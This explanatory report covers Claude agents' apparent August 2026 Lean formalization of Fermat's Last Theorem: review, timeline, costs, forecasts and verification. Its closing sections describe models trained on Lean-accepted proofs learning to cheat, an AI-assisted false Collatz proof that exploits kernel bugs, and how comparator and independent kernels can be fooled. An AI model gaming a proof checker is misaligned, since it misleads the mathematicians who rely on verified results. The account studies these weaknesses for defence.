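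A statement can also be true without meaning what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of machine-written statements with accepted proofs, in which only about 43% matched their intended meaning. On the public platform, people therefore review a project's main goal, the definitions behind it and a list of milestone lemmas. To help them, an agent that sees only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the result with the source. People do not review the other lemmas, because these matter only if they help to prove the goal.

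In the August run, Claude agents reviewed one another's statements, usually before anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic says that this caught several false statements early, without giving a total. Three of the cases in its timeline show what the reviews were like:

- On 15 August, at 10:10 am, an agent found that a statement in one branch of the proof was false. The agents corrected it and had proved the whole branch by 12:54 pm.
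- On the morning of 17 August, a reviewer admitted that it had passed a false lemma. It had argued that a certain case was fine, and another agent then computed the case and found a counterexample. Nobody had yet started on a proof.
- At 8:25 that evening, about an hour and a half before the end of the run, an agent rechecked a lemma that it had approved and another agent had disputed. The objection was right.

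The lemma in the evening case concerned two maps between higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. The reviewer reasoned incorrectly that if the maps give equal results after multiplication by r, the maps must be equal. Multiplication can make different values equal, as on a twelve-hour clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The reviewer's reasoning would have worked if both maps had respected addition, but the lemma did not require that, so one map could be the other shifted by a point that becomes zero when multiplied by r. Claude had made a similar mistake in its own work that afternoon and corrected it immediately.

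Reviews also changed the agents' view of how hard some statements were. On 10 August, an agent checked a lemma that a colleague expected to take days and found that its proof needed all of Ribet's level lowering, which the project's plan listed as months of work. Six days later, a reviewer suggested that a statement Claude had considered fairly hard would follow in a few lines from two lemmas that agents had already proved.

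### The route and the exponents

The proof follows a 154-page exposition from 1995, in which Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor set out the argument of Wiles and of Taylor and Wiles. The agents therefore had to formalize two large results, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and Ribet's level lowering, though only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. Buzzard's more recent route, which the Imperial project follows, avoids both. For the first step, which constructs the Frey curve from a counterexample, the agents followed the Imperial project's blueprint.

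For Mazur's step, the agents followed the argument in Barry Mazur's 1977 paper, though Claude's impression was that people normally cite his 1978 paper. Claude worked out which argument they had used on 12 August, while rereading the finished statements after a remark from a human reviewer. If the Frey curve's mod p representation were reducible, then that curve or a close relative would have a point of order p with rational coordinates, and the 1977 argument rules this out.

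This argument works for 11 and every prime from 17 upwards, but not for 5, 7 or 13. It requires a certain element of a group to be nonzero, and the order of that element is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. For 5, 7 and 13 the fractions are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the order is 1 and the element is zero. For 11 and 17 the fractions are 5/6 and 4/3, so the element is nonzero, and no prime above 13 gives a numerator of 1. On Xena, Buzzard describes the new proof as working only for primes from 17 upwards.

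An earlier formalization covers the small primes, including 11. In it, Alex Best, Christopher Birkbeck, Riccardo Brasca and Eric Rodriguez proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean for the odd regular primes, using ideas that Ernst Kummer developed in the 19th century. Kummer enlarged the whole numbers by adding a complex number ζ with ζᵖ = 1, so that aᵖ + bᵖ splits into p simple factors. The argument would be easy if numbers in this larger system always factored uniquely into primes, but often they do not. A whole number called the class number measures how badly unique factorization fails. The argument still works if p does not divide the class number, in which case p is called regular.

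The smallest irregular prime is 37, so the earlier formalization covers every odd prime up to 31. The new proof starts at 17 or lower, so both cover the primes from 17 to 31. Only the new proof covers the irregular primes, of which there are infinitely many.

### The eleven days

The team launched the run in the early hours of 7 August. Later that day the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem went to the top of the graph. The table lists the main results in Anthropic's timeline, with US Eastern times.

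| Date | Day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 1 | Existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes, which modularity lifting needs |
| 8 August | 2 | Wiles's switch between the primes 3 and 5; about 2,100 theorems proved so far |
| 11 August, 9:40 pm | 5 | Mazur's part: the Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible |
| 12 August | 6 | More than 10,000 theorems proved so far |
| 14 August | 8 | The central step of Ribet's argument, in which the level changes |
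| 15 August | 9 | All sixteen steps of the Eichler–Shimura congruence, which links modular forms to curves, except for one result underneath them |
| 17 August, 11:05 am | 11 | The Langlands–Tunnell theorem, in the case the proof needs |
| 17 August, 10:00 pm | 11 | The last open statement, and with it level lowering, modularity lifting and Fermat's Last Theorem |

Ribet's level lowering and the modularity lifting step remained unproved until the final minute. Agents had sketched both long before and proved many of the pieces, but each still depended on the last open statement. When the platform accepted a proof of that statement at 10 pm, it marked everything that depended on it as proved within seconds. Someone who checked only the famous theorems on the list that afternoon would have seen two of the deepest still unproved, and might have expected weeks more work.

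The agents' own estimates were sometimes much too long. On the morning of 11 August, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part. By mid-afternoon the estimate had fallen to between a few days and a week, and the agents finished that evening. On 16 August, another agent passed Claude a step in the Langlands–Tunnell part with an estimate of "weeks". Claude finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes with a 7,300-line proof, which the platform accepted on the first try. Claude explained that a proof it had written two days earlier already contained most of the difficult mathematics. On 10 August, the plan estimated that level lowering would take months, but the agents completed it a week later. Anthropic selected these cases partly because they were striking, and estimates could also be too short, as with the lemma that turned out to need level lowering.

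The agents proved about 1,000 theorems a day over the first two days of the run and close to 4,000 a day over the last five. Later theorems may have been easier to prove because there were more finished results to build on, or the agents may have been splitting the work into smaller pieces. The daily counts alone are not enough to establish either explanation.

By the end they had proved about 30,300 theorems, and the proof of the final theorem uses 29,511 of them. The team spent the next two days rechecking the proof outside the platform.

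### Size and cost

Besides the 29,511 theorems, the proof contains about 533,000 smaller lemmas, each of which belongs to a single proof file. The whole proof has about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without boilerplate. Each theorem averages about 440 lines, including boilerplate, and 18 small lemmas. The proof is about 86 times as long as the largest of the four earlier projects that Chen and colleagues list for Prove2Me, which has 151,000 lines.

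Anthropic says the run used about six billion output tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model writes, including its reasoning. That is about 200,000 tokens for each theorem and 460 for each line of the finished code. A line of Lean usually takes a few dozen tokens at most, so most of the output must have been something else, such as planning, reviews and failed attempts.

Anthropic used an internal model that it describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Customers paid $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's product page for its successor, *Claude Fable 5.2*. At that price, six billion tokens would cost $300,000, or about $10 per theorem. The figure is only an illustration, as The Next Web noted when it made the same calculation, because Anthropic did not pay its own list price.

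The estimate also leaves out input tokens, the text that the model reads. Anthropic has not published how many there were, but agents usually read far more than they write because they reread their files and earlier work at every step. If they read ten tokens for each one they wrote, the input would add $600,000 at Fable 5.1's full price of $10 per million tokens. However, Anthropic charges much less for text that a model has recently read. At its current rate for such text on Fable 5.2, $0.20 per million tokens, the same input would add only $12,000. At this assumed ratio, the run would have cost a customer between about $310,000 and $900,000.

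The lower end of that range is close to the $290,000 to $430,000 implied by Buzzard's April extrapolation from the $100,000 textbook formalization. The match is partly luck, because the proof needed far more code than expected but each line cost far less. The textbook took about 130,000 lines for 500 to 700 pages (counts differ), or roughly 200 to 250 lines a page. Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines for 2,000 to 3,000 pages, or 4,300 to 6,500 lines a page. The textbook cost about 77 cents a line, while Fermat's Last Theorem, at $300,000, cost a little over 2 cents a line.

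Another large formalization suggests the price can be lower still. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports about 2.8 million lines for roughly $25,000 in AI subscriptions and server rentals, or just under a cent a line. But flat-price subscriptions are hard to compare with a price per token, and the figure excludes the time of the engineers and mathematicians who took part.

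Buzzard wondered on Xena whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. Even $900,000 is less than that, but Anthropic also had to pay for failed attempts, staff, the computers that compiled the code and developing the model. The grant also pays for additions to Mathlib and a guide to the modern argument, which Buzzard doubts Anthropic will write.

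## Why the theorem was thought a hard test, and whether the reasons held

When Buzzard worked out in April how quickly machines might formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, he did it to explain why the answer was too optimistic. He thought the theorem was a much harder target than anything machines had formalized so far. His argument has four premises:

1. The full proof runs to 2,000–3,000 pages, while typical formalization projects up to 2023 had covered at most a few hundred.
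2. The proof uses complicated definitions that Mathlib lacked.
3. AI could not yet write such definitions.
4. AI had succeeded only on carefully chosen targets, whose definitions were either in Mathlib already or easy to write.

If all of this is true, the speed of earlier projects is a poor guide to how long Fermat's Last Theorem would take, because much of the work would be of a kind machines had never done.

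### What machines had formalized by April

The figures in this table come from Buzzard's talk, except for the three weeks spent on the prime number theorem, a figure from *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026).

| Project | Objects involved | Time | Lines of Lean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem (Math Inc) | Prime numbers | 3 weeks | – | – |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (Math Inc) | Volumes, and a lattice built from 24 explicit vectors | 1 week | 200,000 | – |
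| Grinberg's 700-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics (Meta) | Objects that take one or two lines of Lean to define | 1 week | 130,000 | $100,000 |
| Two lemmas from First Proof, a set of research-level questions (Archon) | Polynomials, graphs or matrices | 4 days | 12,000 | $2,000 |

The strong prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, with a tight limit on the error. People had needed a year and a half to formalize the ordinary version. But Min and colleagues point out that the software had help from Mathlib, which already contained the analysis and number theory behind the theorem, and from human experts, who had first broken the proof into small lemmas for it to follow.

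Buzzard looked through the successes for a definition that would have been hard to write, and found none. He compared this with the early history of formalization by hand. The four colour theorem took people five years, the odd order theorem six and the Kepler conjecture eleven, but those proofs are about graphs, finite groups and spheres, and one can explain the theorems to a first-year student. People only later formalized theorems about objects from graduate courses, as in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Buzzard thought that machines were where people had been about five years earlier, and that they could not yet formalize an arbitrary 700-page textbook.

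He knew from experience how long the harder definitions take. He had spent most of 2025 working with several collaborators to define one space of automorphic forms and prove that it is finite-dimensional. The full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs much more work of this kind, and he expected that defining the missing objects would require very careful planning.

The evidence that machines could not do this work was thin. Buzzard had asked an AI to define Hilbert modular forms, a generalization of modular forms that his own route needs. The first attempt was wrong, the second was less wrong, and the third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. This was only one definition, and the attempts improved each time he gave feedback. The day before the talk, the mathematician Bin Dong had asked him how to get software to point out the errors,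 as Buzzard had done.

Min and colleagues held a similar view of the field. They picture a formalized theory as a tower, with axioms at the bottom, then definitions, then supporting lemmas and notation, and the target theorems at the top. The best method they knew of got 71.4% of the top statements right when people had already built everything below, but they wrote that no method "even attempts" the lower layers. They also found only one benchmark devoted to formalizing definitions, and it contained just 86. So nobody had measured well whether machines could build the lower layers, and a claim that they couldn't relied mostly on nobody having seen them do it.

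### The extrapolation that Buzzard rejected

At the textbook project's rate of 700 pages a week, the full proof would have taken three to four weeks. Claude took eleven days, or between 1,270 and 1,910 pages a week. That is about two or three times as fast as the estimate that had made Buzzard laugh. The factor may be smaller, since the agents proved the deep theorems only in special cases and so probably covered fewer pages than the full proof contains.

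If the textbook counts as 700 pages, the agents wrote at least 23 times as many lines of code per page for Fermat's Last Theorem as for the textbook.

Some of the extra code is unrelated to the difficulty of the mathematics. About 2.5 million lines are boilerplate, and according to an assessment by Claude that Anthropic published, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project. Removing both leaves roughly 8 million lines, still at least 14 times as many per page as in the textbook project. Different software also produces code of different lengths, so the ratio is only a rough measure of difficulty. But it fits Buzzard's claim that a page of this proof is much more work than a page of combinatorics.

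At the textbook project's rate of 130,000 lines a week, even 8 million lines would have taken more than a year. In August the agents wrote about 8.3 million lines a week, including boilerplate and copies, which was 64 times that rate. Buzzard's reason for rejecting the extrapolation was sound, but weekly output grew even more than the work per page did.

### The class field theory proof in June

The first strong sign that the argument was weakening came from a problem in a different area. On 20 May 2026, ChatGPT disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The disproof relied on a deep theorem in number theory. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence used its own system to formalize the disproof, but the formalization assumed the deep theorem without proving it.

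The proof of that theorem is more than 100 pages long and uses large parts of global class field theory, which describes a basic family of extensions of number systems such as the rational numbers. Buzzard co-organized a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025. A year later, his group had nearly finished formalizing the local case, which deals with one prime at a time, as a doctoral project. He wrote in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that the global case had "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025.

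On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formalization of the whole disproof with no assumptions beyond the axioms. He had steered the company's new model, Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because a Lean file can contain harmful programs. He found some of the code horrible and some decent, and found that it did prove hard theorems of global class field theory. He wrote that this was perhaps when "the penny really dropped", and that he now considered large AI-written developments of mathematics inevitable.

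This was a counterexample to the claim that machines had succeeded only where the definitions were easy. Alexeev's target was well chosen in that it was famous, but the theory it relied on was neither elementary nor already in Mathlib.

Even so, a cautious forecaster could have used the same project to argue that Fermat's Last Theorem was still a long way off. If the theorem from number theory takes about 100 pages, Sol covered roughly 33 pages a week. At that rate, 2,000 to 3,000 pages would take 60 to 90 weeks, finishing between August 2027 and March 2028. That is later than the optimists' date of April 2027 but well before 2029, and about 40 to 60 times slower than what happened. The estimate fails largely because it assumes that nobody would use more computing power or more agents than one OpenAI employee had used in June.

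Two events in July bore more directly on Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's project needs a Lean version of the theory of finite flat group schemes, which are families of finite groups that vary with the prime one reduces by. He had AI models write an exposition in ordinary language from classic papers and gave it to the company Logos, which was working on his project at a workshop. On the first day, Logos reported that one claim was false and gave an explicit counterexample. The models had misdescribed a standard construction, and Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read the text.

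The day after the workshop, a colleague told Buzzard that Sol had answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's about group schemes. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page argument until somebody formalized it, and four hours later he had a 1,076-line Lean file written by Anthropic's model Fable. He confirmed the result in under five minutes. The question was easy to state with Mathlib's existing definitions, so formalizing it did not test whether a machine could write new ones. The false claim in the exposition is more relevant to his April doubts, because a machine had now caught an error in a construction that a machine had described. Buzzard had done that job himself in the trial with Hilbert modular forms.

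### What the agents had to define

Buzzard was right that definitions were missing. Claude's assessment lists what the agents built because Mathlib lacked it, including deformation rings, Hecke algebras, Tate curves, Néron models, modular curves and their Jacobians, and the Galois representations attached to modular forms. The list also includes finite flat group schemes, which Buzzard had wanted in Lean in July. The agents adapted part of the work on deformation rings from the Imperial project. On Xena, Buzzard adds Fontaine theory, which the proof uses to study Galois representations at the prime p itself.

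The choice of route changed which definitions the agents needed. Hilbert modular forms, the objects in Buzzard's trial, do not appear in Claude's list. The Imperial project needs them because it follows the modern proof, and according to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* it will assume a major theorem about them from the 1980s. The 1995 route works mostly with ordinary modular forms, but it still requires other automorphic forms because it uses the Langlands–Tunnell theorem.

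A passage in Claude's reasoning from 11 August shows why definitions take up so much of the effort. Claude was working on a statement that a certain space V of automorphic forms is finite-dimensional, and it saw that an argument of Roger Godement's would prove this directly. Suppose that D is a region of finite volume and that every φ in V satisfies |φ(x)| ≤ C‖φ‖ at each point x of D, where C is a constant and ‖φ‖² is the integral of |φ|² over D. Choose n functions φ₁, …, φₙ in V that are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. Applying the bound to a suitable combination of them gives

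|φ₁(x)|² + … + |φₙ(x)|² ≤ C².

Integrating both sides over D gives n ≤ C² × vol(D), which limits the dimension of V. The argument takes a few lines, but writing it in Lean first requires defining automorphic forms and the region D, and proving the bound it uses.

Buzzard's group had spent most of 2025 on a similar finite-dimensionality theorem. The agents finished theirs, along with the rest of the Langlands–Tunnell part, in under eleven days. The times are not directly comparable, because the theorems differ and Buzzard's group was also preparing its definitions for Mathlib.

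### The first challenge: Mazur's theorem

Buzzard ended his April talk with two challenges for people who believed autoformalization would completely solve Fermat's Last Theorem. The first was to autoformalize Mazur's theorem. Some rational points on an elliptic curve over the rational numbers give zero when added to themselves enough times. Mazur's theorem lists the 15 groups that such points can form, none of which contains a point of prime order greater than 7.

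One could already state the theorem in Mathlib, but the proof needs integral models of modular curves, which Mathlib did not have. Each point of a modular curve, apart from a few special ones, represents an elliptic curve with some extra structure. An integral model is a version of the modular curve that one can reduce modulo any prime, including the primes where the reduced curve breaks into pieces.

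In the August proof, the agents proved only the case of Mazur's theorem that Fermat's Last Theorem needs, which is that the Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible. Claude's assessment quotes a warning in the repository's limitations file that none of the restricted results, Mazur's included, "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

However, the agents could not avoid the difficult part of Mazur's argument by restricting the result. They had to study the modular curve X₀(p) after reduction modulo p, where it becomes two lines that cross at several points. On the morning of 11 August, Claude was stuck on classifying the line bundles on this curve, which attach a one-dimensional space to each point. It found an algebraic method that, on the part it needed, describes a line bundle by pairs of polynomials, one for each line, whose values at each crossing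 point must agree up to a fixed factor. By that evening the agents had also proved Mazur's theorem that the Eisenstein quotient, a piece of the Jacobian of X₀(p), has only finitely many rational points.

For one prime, they proved the general result for elliptic curves. According to Anthropic's timeline, on the second day of the run the agents finished the case of Mazur's theorem about points of order 19. Any such point gives a rational solution of a certain equation, and an explicit formula turns that solution into a rational point on the elliptic curve

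y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15.

The only rational points on this curve are the point at infinity, (5, 9) and (5, −10). At x = 5, the right-hand side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90, and both 9² + 9 and (−10)² − 10 are also 90. Only a few possibilities remain to rule out.

Taken literally, the first challenge is unmet, because the repository has no proof of the full list of 15 groups. But Buzzard had issued it to test whether machines could prove the part of Fermat's Last Theorem that depends on Mazur's work, and they did. He had predicted that modular curves would be the obstacle, and the agents built enough of the theory to finish the proof.

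### The second challenge: moduli spaces of abelian varieties

Buzzard's second challenge was to write a definition of the moduli spaces of abelian varieties with PEL structure. Abelian varieties are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves, and each point of a moduli space represents one object of a given kind. PEL stands for three kinds of extra structure on an abelian variety: a polarization, which acts roughly as a measure of size; a set of endomorphisms, which are maps from the variety to itself; and a level structure, which marks some of its points of finite order. Buzzard asked for the spaces as algebraic varieties over a number field, together with the universal family, which attaches to each point the abelian variety it represents. He said that every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs these spaces and that the definition would be "extremely hard-won".

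Neither Anthropic's account of the run nor Buzzard's post about the result mentions a general definition of these spaces, and Claude does not list one among what the agents built. The agents apparently avoided needing one by working with special cases. They certainly built modular curves, which are the simplest case because an elliptic curve is an abelian variety of dimension one.

The agents probably needed a second case for level lowering. Ribet's original proof uses curves whose points represent abelian surfaces with an action of a quaternion algebra, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. Claude's reasoning contains traces of this. In the passage about the false lemma on the last evening, Claude considers whether an isomorphism of abelian schemes respects "group law/QM/level", and QM usually stands for quaternionic multiplication. Two days earlier, Claude was planning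 a construction with Drinfeld's p-adic upper half-plane, a standard tool for describing these curves. The excerpts do not show whether the agents defined the whole moduli space of such surfaces with its universal family, or only the parts that the proof uses.

So Buzzard was right that the proof needs spaces of this type, but particular ones are enough. The agents did not have to define the general family, which would have been a separate project.

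### Which premise failed

Buzzard's description of the theorem holds up, because the proof was long and Mathlib did lack the definitions. His description of the earlier successes was accurate in April but out of date by the end of June. Later in 2026 the startup Axiom went further. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company announced its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines. Axiom chose the target itself, but the definitions in the Stacks Project are not easy, and the company says it was unsure at first that the attempt would work.

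Buzzard's premise that AI could not write the necessary definitions turned out to be wrong. It may well have been true when he said it. The textbook project in March used an older Claude model than the August run did, and nobody has tried to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem with the models of early April. But his conclusion that no path led to a full proof by 2029 depended on the premise staying true for most of the next three years, and it stopped being true within about four months. The weak point was the timing, since Buzzard had said that things would change but that he did not know when, and nothing else in his argument helped to predict it.

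He was also judging machine-written definitions by a higher standard than the theorem requires. A Mathlib definition should be general and convenient because other people will build on it for years, which helps to explain why the definition of Riemannian manifolds took so long. The agents only needed definitions that worked for their proof. They defined "modular" and "semistable" as properties of one chosen equation for an elliptic curve, although a curve has many equations and mathematicians want a property of the curve itself. This was enough for the Frey curve, which comes with an equation.

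The definitions still had to be good enough to support the next layer of theorems, and they were. In a comment Anthropic published, Buzzard said the proof had taught him that machine-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on. In August, other agents did the checking that Buzzard had done by hand in his trial with Hilbert modular forms, so an expert no longer had to notice when a first attempt was wrong.

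An unnoticed mistake in an intermediate definition would not have ruined the result either. The final statement mentions only whole numbers and powers, so a mistaken definition of a modular curve cannot change what the theorem means. The agents find out if the mistake makes a later step impossible to prove, and otherwise the theorem is still proved. In Buzzard's second challenge, the definition is the result, so an expert has to judge whether it is the right one. He had presented that challenge as a step towards Fermat's Last Theorem, but it may be the harder test of whether machines can write definitions.

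## What counts as a finished formalization

On 17 August, 25 minutes after Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, someone on Anthropic's team asked in the team chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. A Claude agent answered that until a separate recheck found no problems, the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

People use "formalized" for several achievements, and which one they mean can decide a bet. The table splits completion into eight conditions.

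| Condition | Does the August 2026 formalization meet it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is the intended one | Yes | Anthropic and Buzzard both ran a tool that compares it with a trusted version |
| No `sorry` remains | Yes | The same tool, and Anthropic's build |
| The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms | Yes | The same tool, and Anthropic's build |
| The whole proof compiles as one project | Yes | Builds by Anthropic and Buzzard |
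| An independent kernel accepts it | Yes, according to Anthropic | A run of the checker nanoda |
| Outsiders have reproduced the check | Partly | Buzzard's run, on a machine that Anthropic supplied |
| Mathlib has merged it | No | The repository's own notes rule this out for the code as it stands |
| It proves the named theorems in general form | No | Mazur's, Ribet's and the other deep theorems appear only in the cases needed |

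The first six conditions concern whether readers should believe that a computer has checked a proof of the theorem. The last two concern how useful the code is to other people. Code can still count as a proof if it is outside Mathlib or establishes Ribet's theorem only for the case it needs.

### From 30,000 accepted cards to one proof

Prove2Me compiles each card's proof separately, assuming the statements it uses from other cards. When the last card closed, Lean had accepted about 30,000 such files but had never checked them together. The conclusion that Fermat's Last Theorem was proved therefore came from the platform's database, not from Lean's kernel.

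A database like this can go wrong even if every file in it is correct. Suppose that one card proves that every number in some set is even, but the file that relies on the card assumes that every number in the set is divisible by 4. Both files compile, but the second uses a statement that nobody has proved. A proof might also rely on an undeclared statement, or a chain of cards might lead back to where it started.

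The recheck looked for these faults. According to the agent's message in the chat, the team planned to fetch every card again and recompile it away from the platform. They would check that each proof established exactly its card's statement and assumed only the three standard axioms and the cards it had declared. They would also check that the graph had no cycles and that every branch ended in finished proofs. Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 cards on the morning of 18 August.

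The next day the team built everything as a single Lean project, which the agent had expected to take about a week, mostly to remove duplicates. In an ordinary Lean project, each file imports the real proofs it depends on, and Lean does not compile files that import each other in a circle, so the team no longer had to rely on the platform's records. The team set up the build to fail unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. This also rules out any `sorry`, which Lean records as an additional axiom.

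The same build derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version. Other people wrote Mathlib's statement before the run, so a reader who trusts it does not have to trust any of Claude's definitions.

### What comparator and nanoda add

Anyone who runs the build still has to trust that its output is accurate. A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and these can change how Lean reads the rest of the file. Kyle Miller's joke proof in 2023 worked this way, and Lean's list of axioms for it showed nothing unexpected.

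The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, wrote a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted authors. The user supplies a short reference file that contains the theorem's statement and no proof. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the other settings, among them the names of the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. The documentation of one project on Reservoir describes what happens next:

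1. Comparator compiles the reference file and the submitted proof in a sandbox.
2. It exports both in a plain data format.
3. It compares the two statements and checks the axioms.
4. It replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel.

The export protects the user because it contains only definitions, statements and proofs as data, so any programs the author hid in the source code do not run again when the kernel reads the file.

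For the August formalization, the reference file imports only Mathlib, so a person needs to read a few lines instead of 13 million. Comparator would have rejected both joke proofs from 2023 because their exported statements would have differed from the reference. Jireh Loreaux had redefined powers, and Miller's exported statement would have been "True".

Comparator still depends on Lean's kernel being correct. To guard against a kernel bug, Anthropic also ran nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and it accepted every declaration in the proof. Anthropic had first changed nanoda to make it faster, which could be a concern because Anthropic had the most to gain from a good result. However, the changes are small and public, and Anthropic says they don't affect the rules for accepting a proof.

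Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself before announcing the result on Xena. On a machine with 96 cores, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. According to Claude's assessment of the project, a clean build took 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory. Few mathematicians own such a computer, and Anthropic gave Buzzard access to one.

His check is therefore independent of Anthropic's staff but not of its hardware, and he does not mention running nanoda. Tampering with the machine would be reckless for a company, since the code is public and anyone who rented a similar machine could expose the fraud in a day. Still, the strongest outside check would be for someone unconnected to Anthropic to build the code on their own computer and check it with both kernels, and nobody seems to have published such a check.

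### When the checker is wrong

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a false theorem. In the summer of 2026, people found several in Lean, often with the help of AI models, and some affected the kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the most famous case, notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

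Trail of Bits published a spoof proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 9 September, five days after Anthropic's announcement. It worked only by accepting a compiled program's answer without checking it, which adds an entry to the list of axioms the proof depends on. The fault, which did not involve the kernel, affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The August formalization cannot depend on this bug, because a fourth axiom would have made Anthropic's build fail and comparator reject the proof.

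The Collatz case is more troubling. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In Lean, people define a new type of object by listing the ways to build one. A tree, for example, might be a label and a list of smaller trees. Lean calls this definition nested because the smaller trees sit inside another type, the list. The kernel handles nested definitions by generating an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary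 type and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof had a meaningless expression as that parameter, which made it possible to derive a contradiction.

Ordinary Lean code cannot trigger this bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the expression and rejects it. The disproof bypassed that stage by running a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), which announced the repair, Comparator does not protect against the bug, because the bad definition survives the export and the kernel makes the same mistake when it replays the proof.

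Nanoda failed too, even though it did check the position that Lean's kernel skipped, because an unrelated bug elsewhere in its code let the meaningless expression through. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out a week before Kiran Gopinathan reported the Lean bug on 28 July. The copy of nanoda that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. The Lean team pushed its own fix within an hour.

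De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof had needed a different bug in each of two programs. He also concluded that people must use the current version of both. A second kernel helps less if it shares code with the first. Lean4lean, another checker, had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

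### The versions behind the August checks

Further repairs followed while the Claude agents were working. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists fixes for five definite soundness bugs, including the Collatz bug. Only two of the five could fool somebody who used comparator without a second kernel. Patrick Hulin found one of the other three with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting it requires a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and that such a program has cruder ways to cheat. On 21 August, four days after the run, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) made the kernel stricter again about how a new type may refer to itself.

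These dates matter because Claude's assessment mentions moving the proof from Lean 4.30, which is older than all of these fixes, to Lean 4.33. The move required individual repairs to 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files. The files Anthropic released were therefore probably checked by a kernel with the Collatz bug fixed, although the company's timeline doesn't give the exact version of Lean or nanoda.

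Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a soundness bug that was still present even in Lean 4.33.0. The kernel stored which expressions it had already found to be equal and looked them up by short numerical fingerprints. If someone built different expressions with matching fingerprints, the kernel could treat them as equal and accept a proof of a contradiction. The same error occurred when the kernel replayed an exported proof, so comparator would not have helped. Kernels that derive the relevant rules independently, including nanoda, reject the proof, so running nanoda as Anthropic did would have caught this fake proof.

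### The $256 wager

Two people who work with formal methods, the use of logic to prove things about programs and mathematics, have bet $256 on whether a false Lean proof will fool the experts for a while. The loser pays a charity that the winner chooses. For the bet to come out yes, all of the following must happen:

- Within a year of the bet's publication, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
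- The proof attracts discussion on the Lean community's chat server, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it.
- The proof turns out to be flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a subtle bug in Lean.
- The experts need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw.

Both expect more soundness bugs, and expect AI models to exploit some of them. They disagree about how quickly people will notice. The one who bets on yes argues that companies now train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. The other, who reviews Lean code for a living, argues that people can inspect a Lean proof in so many ways that a trick is unlikely to survive all of them. For instance, the bad definition in the Collatz proof produces an error as soon as somebody writes it out as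 normal source code. He is less confident that people would catch a small exploit inside a very large proof, since they can audit a short file well but not millions of lines.

The bet is about some future proof and implies nothing about whether the August formalization is sound. It also cannot measure how many false proofs exist, because a flaw nobody finds counts as a no.

### Is there a bug behind this proof?

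A false proof is very unlikely to pass both the kernel and nanoda by accident. The known kernel bugs are triggered only by a malformed definition sent to the kernel by an unusual route, or by expressions built so that their fingerprints coincide. An agent that writes ordinary proofs has no reason to produce either. If one did so by chance, the proof would also have to trigger a fault in nanoda at the same spot.

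Deliberate cheating is harder to dismiss. The Collatz proof shows that one file can exploit two kernels at once and that an AI model can help to write it. Cheating would also be harder to spot in a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the proof is enormous and everyone already believes its conclusion. An accepted disproof of a famous conjecture, by contrast, makes experts suspicious immediately.

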